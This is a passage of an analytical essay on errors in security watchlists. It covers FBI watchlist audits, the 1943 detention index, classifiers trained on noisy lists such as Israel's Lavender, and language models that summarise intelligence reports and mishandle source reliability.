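Controls were weakest for people the FBI had never investigated. Its fingerprint division had forwarded the names of an estimated 50,000 military detainees, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq. The list contained about 400,000 people in September 2008, so these detainees may have made up as much as an eighth of it.

Officials in the fingerprint division said they were only a "conduit" for the Defense Department, which had used its own criteria to decide who was a suspected terrorist. Officials at the counterterrorism center said they were concerned about how little information came with the names and about who owned the records. The fingerprint division had no formal process for updating or removing the records. Several agencies had handled each nomination, but probably none outside the Defense Department had properly examined the case against the person.

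How the military chose these names matters because, if it flagged a detainee on a bad tip, the FBI's process would not have caught the error. Some coalition officers believed that most people detained in Iraq had been arrested by mistake. That estimate can't be applied directly to the watchlist, since the military flagged only the detainees it believed to be terrorists. Members of one FBI team that collected fingerprints overseas did not know that their work led to watchlist nominations.

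After the auditors asked about the detainees, the fingerprint division and the Defense Department agreed that the military would handle its own nominations. The FBI also promised to review the old nominations.

### What had improved by 2014

The next audit followed the attempted airliner bombing of December 2009 and covered the FBI's changes up to 2012. The auditors found no subjects of terrorism investigations whom the FBI had failed to nominate, whereas the earlier audit had found such failures in 15 percent of cases, according to Courthouse News. Government Executive's *The FBI Has Built a Better Terrorist Watchlist* quoted the Inspector General as saying that the FBI had rewritten its policy, reorganized the unit that processed nominations, automated some of the work, set deadlines and created a team to measure whether staff met them.

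This is the clearest measured improvement in the series, but the improvement is in compliance with a rule that requires the FBI to list everybody under an international terrorism investigation, including those under preliminary inquiry. Auditors found that the FBI had broken this rule in 15 percent of cases by leaving out a name. Some of the missing people may have been innocent, and fixing the problem adds them to the list. An audit can therefore make a list more complete by the list's own standard while lowering its precision.

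It was less clear whether removals had improved. For people who were not under investigation, the FBI took an average of 44 business days to add a name and about 78 days to remove one. The 60-day average from 2009 covered only late removals of people the FBI had investigated, so we can't tell from these two figures whether removals had become slower. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the FBI still sometimes missed suspects entirely if it had no open investigation of them.

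After the attempted bombing, the screening center temporarily changed the status of several groups of people but could not easily produce a list of the records it had changed, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2014). Emergency changes are hard to reverse without a record of whom they affected. The center and its partner agencies adopted new procedures for such events in July 2010.

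### The order of 1943

The auditors in all these cases assumed that the watchlist should exist, but the Attorney General who ordered the FBI to give up its detention list in 1943 opposed having that list at all.

The Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated US intelligence agencies in the 1970s, reported that Attorney General Robert Jackson created a Justice Department unit in 1940 to supervise the FBI's custodial detention program. The unit wanted to read the reports on each person. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, objected that the reports might leak and that exposing informants would endanger their lives. After five months of negotiation, the Justice Department ordered the FBI to hand over its dossiers. In return, the department agreed not to disclose an informant without the FBI's approval, and to take no formal action against anyone if that might interfere with an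 investigation.

There was a serious argument for the program, which was meant to let the government decide case by case whom to arrest in a war instead of detaining whole groups. The government still detained Japanese Americans en masse in 1942, although Hoover opposed it.

On 16 July 1943 Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, ordered the department and the FBI to abandon the list. Biddle wrote that the evidence was inadequate, the standards were defective and the system for classifying people was "inherently unreliable". He added that nobody could determine how dangerous a person was without considering the time and circumstances, and that trying to do so was "impractical, unwise, and dangerous".

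Biddle's objection applies to any list whose category is vague. An auditor with perfect access could find out whether somebody had joined a party or delivered a bomb, but there may be no fact about whether somebody was "dangerous". If there isn't, no audit could count the people who never belonged on the list.

Hoover sent instructions to the field offices on 14 August. The FBI interpreted Biddle's order as ending only the classifications made by the Justice Department's own unit and leaving the FBI's list intact. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *FBI Memo Launches Notorious Custodial Detention Index*, Hoover then renamed the list the Security Index. Investigations to support the list remained a significant part of the Bureau's work.

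Biddle had the authority to abolish the list but evidently no reliable way to check that the FBI had obeyed. A better order would have specified which files to destroy and required someone outside the Bureau to confirm their destruction. The watchlist auditors made a similar check on a small scale in 2007, when they reviewed 36 deletions and found that staff had handled all of them properly. But in 2009 they found at least one case in which the FBI had tried to use an intelligence report to put the subject of a closed investigation back on the watchlist, which FBI policy prohibited.

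### Comparing the remedies

The watchlist audits provide the best evidence for making a named person responsible for removing each entry. Without a named owner, a record could stay on the list for years because every agency thought it belonged to another. But naming an owner is not enough, since each investigation in the 2009 sample had a case agent and the FBI still removed most people late. Nominations improved after the FBI added deadlines and a team to measure compliance. It would make sense to treat removals the same way, with a deadline at least as strict as the one for adding a name.

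An expiry date takes people off the list even if the entry's owner forgets to remove them. The 59 people in the 2009 audit stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed. If their entries had expired automatically, none of them would have stayed on for more than 365. But a real threat could also drop off because somebody forgot to renew the entry. An agency that failed to nominate everyone it should have in 15 percent of its cases would probably miss some renewals too.

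Renewals also take time. Reviewing 400,000 people every two years means 200,000 reviews a year. At an hour each, these would take about 100 full-time analysts, while the screening center had 34 people in its nominations and data quality unit in March 2007. With too few analysts, entries would be renewed without a proper review. A rule requiring less work would apply expiry dates only to entries with no open investigation, and would move the most serious ones to a list with milder consequences until they were reviewed. The FBI had no policy for periodically reviewing people it kept on the list after closing their cases, so those people could stay there indefinitely.

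There is also good evidence for thorough review against clear criteria, which cut the No Fly List by more than half. Reviewers need to read the underlying documents and have some independence from whoever made the nomination. The detainee records show that sending a case through more agencies does not guarantee this independence. A second agency can also make removal harder. In one case, the FBI tried to remove someone after prosecutors declined to bring charges, but staff at the counterterrorism center recommended keeping the record.

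Random-sample audits are the only remedy here that could estimate how many entries are wrong, though they would correct few entries directly. Suppose auditors drew 400 people at random and reinvestigated each from the original sources. If they found no adequate basis for listing 60 of them, they would estimate that 15 percent of the whole list lacked an adequate basis, give or take about 3.5 points. An audit would be expensive but far cheaper than reviewing everybody, and repeating it every few years would show whether the list was getting better or worse.

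Even this audit would mostly find listings with weak evidence, which doesn't prove that the people listed were innocent. Auditors could measure reviewers' errors better by submitting test nominations for invented people, some with copied reports or vague accusations, and counting how many were accepted, because they would know for certain that these people didn't belong on the list. The test would only measure how well reviewers catch the faults the auditors thought of, and an experienced liar might think of others.

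### Telling people they are listed

None of these checks uses what the listed person knows. An accused shopkeeper might tell an investigator that the informant owes him money, or that he himself was in another city on the day of the supposed meeting. To do so, he has to know about the accusation, and preferably what it is based on.

In 2007, screening center officials told the auditors that refusing to say who was on the watchlist protected counterterrorism operations, intelligence objectives and the people doing that work.

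Their argument is strongest for groups that could use the answers to test their own members. If ten recruits asked whether they were on the list, and the government told the truth, the group could send the ones who weren't. Members who learned they were listed might also change passports, destroy evidence or go into hiding. Disclosing the reasons for an entry can also expose an informant, as Hoover warned, especially if only two people attended the meeting described.

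The objection that notice would alert a recruit mostly fails for a flight ban, because he can find out by trying to board a plane. It has almost no force for detention, because prisoners already know that the government suspects them. It is stronger for the rest of the watchlist, where extra screening could have an innocent explanation. The case for notice is therefore strongest for flight bans and detention, where a wrong entry does the most harm.

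A list's precision also affects the balance. Telling everyone on the looser list from earlier would warn 950 members of the violent organization and give 29,970 innocent people a chance to object. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the members would do with the warning and what happens to people on the list. The government could reasonably keep the list secret if it leads only to half an hour of questions, but secrecy is much harder to defend if innocent people lose their jobs or their liberty.

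The risk to informants is mainly a reason to withhold some of the evidence from listed people, and a government can often do that and still tell them they are listed. It is a much weaker reason to keep the evidence from an independent reviewer. The FBI shared its dossiers with Jackson's unit on the condition that the department protect the bureau's informants, and the court that reviewed Parhat's case did not require the government to name its sources.

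A reviewer who sees the whole file but never speaks to the listed person will still miss some false accusations. The reviewer could interview the person without revealing the source, by asking open questions about debts, family disputes, former business partners and anybody who might want them arrested. If the person mentioned the informant, the reviewer would have good reason to look at the accusation again.

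## Training a classifier on a list

A reviewer can reopen an accusation because the file usually holds some trace of who made it. An engineer who trains a classifier on a list may discard that trace and keep only a yes or no label for each person.

### From a list to scores and back to a list

In the invented district of 10,000 adults, 100 people belong to an underground party, and the police have listed 200 people, 60 of them members. The engineer builds a table with a row for every adult and a column for each fact the police hold on everybody, such as age, address, phone contacts and travel. These facts are called features. The last column holds the training label, which is 1 for people on the list and 0 for everyone else.

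A learning algorithm then adjusts a formula for scoring people by their features until listed people tend to score high and unlisted people low. The score estimates the chance that somebody with these features is *on the list*. The police want to know the chance that the person is in the party, but the table doesn't record party membership.

Finally, the engineer scores the whole population, including people nobody has ever reported, and picks a cut-off. Everyone above it goes on a new list. Lowering the cut-off adds names without any new evidence.

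### Random errors

A classifier can be better than the list it learned from. Whether it is depends on how the errors in the list arose.

In the simplest useful model, called class-conditional noise, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category. Every innocent person has the same chance *α* of being listed, and every member has the same chance *β* of being missed. Then

P(listed | features) = *α* + (1 − *α* − *β*) × P(member | features).

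In the district, *α* is 140 out of 9,900, or 1.4 percent, and *β* is 40 percent. Under the formula, people who are more likely to be members are also more likely to be listed, as long as *α* and *β* add up to less than 1. A model trained on the list will therefore rank people correctly if it has enough data. If the engineer also knows *α* and *β*, the engineer can solve the formula for the chance of membership.

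Suppose 50 adults in the district often travel at night and half of them are party members. Another 200 adults live in a hamlet, and five of them are members. The table compares two lists, each with 200 names, of which 60 are members. In one, the 140 false entries are scattered at random. In the other, they all come from a family feud with people in the hamlet.

| Group | Adults | Members | Listed, with random errors | Listed, with errors from the feud |
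|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night travelers | 50 | 25 | 15 (30 percent) | 15 (30 percent) |
| The hamlet | 200 | 5 | 6 (3 percent) | 143 (72 percent) |
| Everyone else | 9,750 | 70 | 179 (2 percent) | 42 (0.4 percent) |

Suppose the model's only input is each person's group, and the police flag everyone in a group with a score above 20 percent. Using a model trained on the first list, they flag the 50 night travelers. Half of them are members, so the model's precision is 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for the list. The model is more precise because it averages out the list's random errors.

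### Errors with a pattern

A model trained on the second list flags the night travelers and the entire hamlet. Only 30 of these 250 people are members, so its precision is 12 percent. The two lists were equally accurate, but the feud left a pattern that the model could learn. Data from ten more districts with similar feuds would only increase the model's confidence when it flags hamlets like this one.

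Quotas also leave patterns in a list. If officials fill a quota with farmers who paid the party's taxes, a model trained on the list learns to flag poor farmers. It would learn just as easily from a clerical mistake, such as the miscoded Phoenix field.

When police investigate selectively, a member whom nobody investigated has the same label as an innocent person. Positive-unlabeled learning can partly correct for this by treating unlisted people as unknown instead of innocent. In its basic form, the method assumes that every listed person is a member and that the police were equally likely to find any member. If they found 60 percent of members, dividing a person's predicted chance of being listed by 0.6 gives their chance of being a member. But if they investigated only students, the model will mostly learn what student members look like.

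*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) uses the term "instance-dependent noise" for errors that depend on the individual example as well as its true category. Most errors in security lists are probably of this kind, since having enemies or living near a police post affects who gets accused.

### What correction methods can do

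*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) compares several of the many methods for finding and correcting wrong labels by the share of labels they leave wrong. One method, DOCTA, checks each example's label against those of similar examples. Another, SELC, corrects labels using predictions from early in training, when a model has typically learned the common patterns but not yet memorized the exceptions.

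These ideas suit isolated mistakes. In the hamlet, most people similar to a falsely accused villager are also on the list, so a majority check would keep the false label and might even add the 57 villagers whom nobody had accused. Most night travelers are unlisted, so the same check could remove the 15 real members among them. Early predictions would not help much either, because the feud is one of the most common patterns in the data.

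In recent experiments, the type of error also mattered. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) notes that image classifiers have more trouble when wrong labels are plausible, such as "dog" for a cat, than when they are arbitrary. To build 90 test settings, Islam and colleagues took examples whose correct labels they knew, degraded them by blurring pictures or deleting values, and had a pool of classifiers label the results. Two popular methods for learning from bad labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed in ways they had not under similar amounts of noise from unreliable labelers.

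These tests used photographs, handwritten digits and a standard table of personal data, so they don't show how well a method would repair a security service's list. The researchers also knew the correct labels from the start. Methods that use a small set of clean labels, like those compared in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026), seem the most promising for lists, but investigators would have to produce those labels. If they independently rechecked 50 of the listed villagers and found only one member, the engineer would learn that the hamlet's labels were bad.

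### Estimating each informer's error rate

If several informers have judged the same people, a researcher can sometimes estimate how accurate each informer is without knowing who is guilty. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979.

The method estimates two rates for each informer, the chance *a* of accusing a member and the chance *b* of accusing a non-member. It starts with a provisional verdict on each suspect, such as the majority view, and estimates every informer's rates from these verdicts. It then uses the rates to recalculate the odds that each suspect is a member. Each accusation multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio *a* ÷ *b*, and each clearance multiplies them by (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*).

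The computer repeats the two steps until the numbers settle.

This works because accurate informers tend to agree with each other. Take the simple case where each informer is equally accurate about members and non-members. If informers A and B are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their errors are independent, then

2 × (share of suspects they agree on) − 1 = (2*p* − 1) × (2*q* − 1).

With a third informer, C, there are three pairs and three unknown accuracies. Suppose A and B agree on 58 percent of suspects, and C agrees with each of them on 62 percent. If all three do better than guessing, the only solution is that A and B are right 70 percent of the time and C 80 percent.

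Now suppose half the suspects are members and B repeats whatever A says. A and B agree on every suspect, and C still agrees with them 62 percent of the time. The method therefore estimates an accuracy of 100 percent for A and B and only 62 percent for C, which ranks the best informer last. Adding more suspects will not correct this error.

Informer networks are full of this kind of dependence. Engineers can build versions of the method that allow for copying, but they need to know where each claim came from to have some idea of who might have copied whom. Most denunciations are also unsuitable for the method because the accuser names one neighbor and gives no opinion on anyone else.

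### Testing a classifier against the list

Engineers usually test a classifier on examples they held back from training. If the labels for those examples come from the same list as the training labels, the test can favor the worse model.

| Model trained on | Flagged people who are on the list | Flagged people who are members |
|---|---|---|
| List with random errors | 15 of 50 (30 percent) | 25 of 50 (50 percent) |
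| List with errors from the feud | 158 of 250 (63 percent) | 30 of 250 (12 percent) |

The model that learned the feud is about a quarter as precise as the other model, though it looks twice as precise on the standard test.

Even an excellent test result can mislead. Suppose 70 percent of the people on a list belong there, and 90 percent of the people a model flags are on the list. If being flagged says nothing about which entries are wrong, 70 percent of the flagged people on the list are members. If 1 percent of unlisted people are members, and this also holds for the unlisted people the model flags, its true precision is

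0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.631, or about 63 percent.

The 90 percent an engineer might report would measure how well the model reproduces the list. The true precision could be higher or lower than 63 percent. If the false entries were scattered, the model would probably flag the correct ones more often. If the false entries were easier to predict, as in the hamlet, perhaps only half of the flagged people on the list would be members, and precision would be about 45 percent.

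### Lavender

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, is the best-known account of a classifier trained on known suspects. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served during the war in Gaza. They said the classifier, also called Lavender, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets for bombing.

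The army trained Lavender on data about known operatives. A source who had worked with the data science team told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defense workers. The source thought this made the system more likely to pick out civilians with similar communication patterns. As in the hamlet problem, the questionable labels came from identifiable groups with habits of their own.

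The known operatives may also have been unrepresentative. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, yet most of the people Lavender marked were junior. If the training examples were mainly more senior people, the model had to extrapolate from them to junior operatives. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded from an Israeli officer's presentation that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, used positive-unlabeled learning. It objected that the method involves much "unsubstantiated guesswork". This is a little unfair to the method, which can work well when its assumptions hold, but there is good reason to doubt they held in Gaza.

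War could also have changed what the features meant. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggested that a "target machine" could count frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious. In October 2023 the army ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza within 24 hours. After that, a new address was weak grounds for suspicion. Outsiders don't know whether Lavender used this feature or whether engineers adjusted for the displacement.

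### The 90 percent figure

According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found Lavender 90 percent accurate at identifying an affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved its use on a large scale.

A random sample was appropriate, and several hundred people are enough to keep the sampling error to a few percentage points. A bigger concern is that if the staff checked the results against the same intelligence that had supplied the training labels, they partly measured agreement with the army's existing beliefs. "Affiliation with Hamas" is also broad, because Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force. Abraham takes the result to mean that 10 percent of the people marked were not in the military wing, but the true share could be higher.

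The result also applied only to the cut-off in use at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at officers to produce more. At times the system marked police officers and civil defense workers because the army defined operatives more broadly. Suppose the cut-off that was checked flagged 20,000 people, 90 percent of them correctly. If a lower cut-off added 17,000 people, half of them correctly, precision would fall to 72 percent, but officers could still quote the 90 percent figure.

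The demand for targets apparently came from the top of the government. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Phoenix officials under similar pressure had to find or invent each name, whereas an officer with a scoring system can meet the demand by moving the cut-off.

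### Twenty seconds of review

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly checking that the person was male, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. At that rate, the army could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours of work.

The check would have caught an operative's phone that his wife was now using, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said that the latter kind of case made up most of Lavender's mistakes. Better training labels would not have prevented those mistakes either, because the system had matched the phone to the wrong person.

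The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects this account in a statement it last updated in October 2026. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" for cross-referencing existing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. According to the statement, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorized officer must approve it, and a commander must assess each strike individually. The IDF also says its tools make errors less likely, but it gives no error rate.

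Like the CIA's briefing on Phoenix, this is better evidence of the rules than of how often people followed them. The claim that Lavender is only a database is also hard to reconcile with a public lecture in 2023, in which the head of the AI center at the army's Unit 8200 described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. "Lavender" may refer to the database, and the scoring tool may have another name. The more important dispute is over how carefully people reviewed the results, and the public evidence on that comes mostly from anonymous officers.

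### What has come out since

Several later publications give similar accounts, but they are not independent confirmations. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe how Lavender turns a few confirmed cases into scores for the whole population. Rehak credits journalists for what is known about the data behind it. The documentary *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. That is more than the six original sources, but Abraham had already used some of the testimony in earlier articles, so the 24 may include those six.

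+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported that, as of May 2025, Israeli military intelligence had a list of 47,653 named people whom it considered active in the two groups' military wings. Sources said the army had compiled it from the groups' captured documents, which the journalists could not verify. Somebody with access to both lists could count how many of the 37,000 people Lavender marked also appear among the 47,653. That would be a much better test than the original sample, provided nobody had used Lavender to build the second list.

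The 83 percent in the article's title is the share of a total death toll of 53,000 that remains after subtracting about 8,900 named operatives whom the army believed it had killed or probably killed. It is not Lavender's error rate, since many of the others may have been relatives or neighbors of a target. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the early weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. If every target were correctly identified and each strike killed one target and ten civilians, civilians would still make up 91 percent of the dead. The army did not dispute the database figures when +972 Magazine first asked about them, but three weeks later it called them incorrect.

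### When the output becomes training data

Suppose the police in the invented district add everyone the model flagged to their list and retrain the model. The share of the hamlet on the list rises from 72 to 100 percent, although nobody has made a new accusation. The model now looks more accurate, and the police may become more confident that the hamlet supports the party.

The same thing can happen less directly if police use the model to decide where to patrol. Suppose two neighborhoods have equal amounts of crime, but officers recorded 60 offenses in the first and 40 in the second because they patrolled the first more. If they then use a model that assigns most patrols to the first neighborhood, they will record even more of its crime and less of the second's.

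Lum and Isaac demonstrated this risk in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran a published predictive policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested drug use was fairly widespread across the city, but the algorithm concentrated on areas where police had already recorded many drug offenses. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. This simulation does not show what any police force did.

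In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Richardson, Schultz and Crawford identified 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful or biased police practices. Records from such periods can include false reports and unjustified arrests. The study makes a good case that bad records could have entered the predictive systems, but it did not measure how much they changed the predictions.

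Some of the army's casualty records from Gaza would have made poor training data. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". One battalion recorded about 100 people it had killed as terrorists, though an officer said that all but two had been unarmed. If engineers had used these deaths as examples of militants, the model would have learned to flag similar people. There is no public evidence that the army did this.

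A service can limit this feedback by marking which entries came from the model and leaving them out of training until somebody confirms them with evidence the model did not use. It also needs to investigate some people the model did not flag, or it will never find the members the model misses.

### The case for the classifier

Officials also act on grudges, copy each other and respond to quotas, and nobody can inspect how they reach their judgments. A classifier gives the same record the same score every time, whereas Samet's captains disagreed on whether "usually reliable" meant 55 or 90 percent. B. made a similar argument for Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

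Experiments are also much easier to run on a classifier. An auditor could take 1,000 records, change only the address to the hamlet, and see how far the scores rise. Nobody could run that test on thousands of officials without their noticing. If the auditor finds a fault, engineers can fix it once and apply the fix everywhere, whereas retraining a police force takes years and may not work.

These are real advantages, and the model in the district did improve on its list when the errors were random. But the auditor's experiment shows only that the hamlet affects the score. To learn whether it *should*, somebody has to find out who in the hamlet belongs to the party. A uniform system also repeats its mistakes, so a bad label in the training data can affect everyone it scores, whereas one prejudiced official might harm the people in one district.

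The advantages also depend on the service continuing to test the system and acting on the results. According to Abraham's sources, the army tested Lavender once before approving it, then reduced human review and kept changing the cut-off. In a sounder procedure, analysts who could not see the scores would audit a random sample from each score range. Each time the army lowered the cut-off, it would need to check a sample of the people this added before attacking any of them. These people have the lowest scores on the list, so the model is most likely to be wrong about them.

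## Language models that combine intelligence reports

A classifier such as Lavender needs a table of facts about each person, but a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots like Claude and ChatGPT, can work from the reports themselves. An analyst can ask what the files contain on a man and get a clear one-page summary in under a minute. This is very useful to a service with more reports than its staff can read, but the summary may leave out the details a careful reader would want to check.

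### From the files to a finished report

Suppose the police in the invented district hold three reports on the carpenter accused of collecting dues for the underground party. The first is a police report, graded B2, in which a trusted informer passes on what he heard from a cousin. The second is an army officer's later summary of that report, which leaves out its grade and where it came from. In the third, a neighbor who has never informed before calls the carpenter a party official, and the handler grades the neighbor F. According to a note in the file, nobody has searched the carpenter's shop.

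A detective asks a chatbot connected to these files whether the carpenter belongs to the party. The software typically takes four steps.

| Step | What the software does | What can vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Finds the passages most similar to the question | The B2 and the F, if they appear in page headers and the software fetches only paragraphs |
| Summarize | Shortens each passage | The cousin, and words such as "reportedly" |
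| Merge | Combines passages that agree | The fact that the army got its claim from the police |
| Write up | Puts the result in the service's standard format | The difference between "nobody searched the shop" and "a search found nothing" |

The detective might then read that three sources, including the army, link the carpenter to the party, when the police actually have one second-hand story and one accusation from an untested source.

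Retrieval also misses evidence that better summaries can't recover. A search for passages about the carpenter won't return reports from informers who know the party well but have never mentioned him, even though their silence is evidence in his favor.

A model can also repeat the Phoenix database's mistake of turning blanks into "No". For example, it might call the neighbor "unreliable" when the service has no record of him. These errors are avoidable, since an engineer can attach the grade to every passage and instruct the model to keep it. People lose the same details without software, as Parhat's tribunal did when "said to be" became a plain statement on the cover sheet.

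### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

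According to Schuler's (2026) summary of CNN's account, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

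The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because commanders would reasonably assume that a report in the standard format had been through the standard checks. They might have been more suspicious of a raw chatbot answer.

It isn't clear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up its conclusion, but the chatbot could also have confused two ships or misread a vague cargo description. Asking for a document behind every claim would have helped the analyst catch an invention, which would have had none, but might not have exposed a misread manifest, because the chatbot would have cited a genuine document.

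The news coverage is a small case of circular reporting. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and several other articles retell the story, but they rely on CNN's four sources, so they don't confirm it. One retelling also introduced an error. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations analyst discovers that AI generated the report. In the CNN paragraphs quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), the analyst puts the report together and other officials find the problem. Software that merged these articles could easily state that the analyst caught the mistake.

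CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that the military had no joint guidelines for catching them. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these accounts without knowing how many AI-assisted reports were right, or how often analysts misidentify cargo without AI.

### Copies that count as confirmation

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how models choose between sources that disagree. They gave 13 models pairs of tables that conflicted on one fact about an invented person, place or organization, such as a person's nationality. They attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users or private individuals, and measured how much the attributions changed the probability of each answer.

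Eleven of the 13 models favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. That preference is sensible for looking up a date of birth, but it would suit Parhat's file poorly, because some of the claims in it may have come from the government he had fled.

The researchers then pitted a government agency against social media users and added support for the users' version in three ways.

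| What the researchers added | Average change in the models' preference | Version the models then favored |
|---|---|---|
| The same user's table a second time | 30 points | Social media |
| An identical table from another user | 34 points | Social media |
| Another user's name on the existing table | 6 points | Government |

A second copy from the same user changed the answers about five times as much as a second user's name did. The models responded mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of people it came from. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking.

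These models come from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and they had to answer without first reasoning step by step. This probably made them look worse. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), where models summarized a topic from one reliable and one unreliable document, models that reasoned first did much better than those that didn't. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, beat the company's larger GPT-4o.

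Repetition bias is also partly fixable. Schuster and colleagues retrained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This retraining and an instruction to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 33 to 7 points in the comparison between government and social media sources, although the training had used neither type of source.

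Intelligence files contain more reworded copies, like the army officer's summary, than exact ones. Repetition may still influence a model when the wording changes. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which repeated paraphrases changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of diverse documents did.

### Newer models with all the facts

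In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave newer models problems with exact answers. A hidden statement is either true or false, and two sources each make three reports about it. Each report is right 65 percent of the time. The researchers varied how closely the errors in one source's reports were related, from independent errors to exact copies of the same report. They told the models the starting probability, the reports' reliability, the strength of the dependence and which reports shared a source.

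The table applies their figures to a case where all six reports agree and the statement started with a 50 percent chance of being true.

| Correlation within a source | Independent reports that its three are worth | Correct probability | If every report counts in full | If each source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 98 percent | 98 percent | 78 percent |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 89 percent | 98 percent | 78 percent |
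| 0.6 | 1.3 | 83 percent | 98 percent | 78 percent |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 78 percent | 98 percent | 78 percent |

When the researchers grouped the reports by source, or added a note warning against both overcounting and undercounting, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each came within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct answer on at least 2,970 of 2,976 problems.

Two cheaper models erred in opposite directions. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies of one report as worth about 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna stayed near the starting probability and responded to the evidence only about 28 percent as strongly as it should have. Both ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of a weaker model from that of less reasoning.

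Shao and colleagues did not test people, but their results can be compared with earlier experiments. Edwards's students gave far more cautious estimates than the computer that multiplied their ratios. Opus and Sol did the whole calculation from a written description, including the dependence that Edwards had deliberately kept out of his experiment. The two models would almost certainly beat unaided analysts on this narrow task.

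Telling the model to count each source once is meant to prevent double counting, but it can also make the model ignore valid reports. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction perfectly and ignored four valid reports out of six, which made their answers wrong by about 21 percentage points on a typical problem. The same instruction made Haiku worse on independent reports and better on copies. Counting each source once is crude in the same way as the three-report rule, because an informer who sees the carpenter collect dues on three different evenings learns something new each time.

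For the best models, finding out how the reports depend on each other is now harder than the arithmetic. The researchers told the models about these dependencies, but real files rarely record them. Even when a file does contain a warning, a model may not use it. Shao and colleagues cite *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of fictional cases, as evidence that a model can recognize cues about reliability or shared origin without using them in its answer.

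The experiment also does not test calibration on real intelligence. To test this, a service would have to collect claims that a model rated as 80 percent likely to be true and check whether about 80 percent of them were. Samet wanted the same test for officers, and the same shortage of ground truth makes it difficult for models.

### Old records and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US campaign against Iran, bombs hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the bombs killed over 170 people, mostly students, and that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon was using the Maven Smart System to identify its most important targets. According to Air Force Times, the system combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar and signals intelligence, and uses Claude to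 help rank targets. Critics quickly blamed AI for the school bombing.

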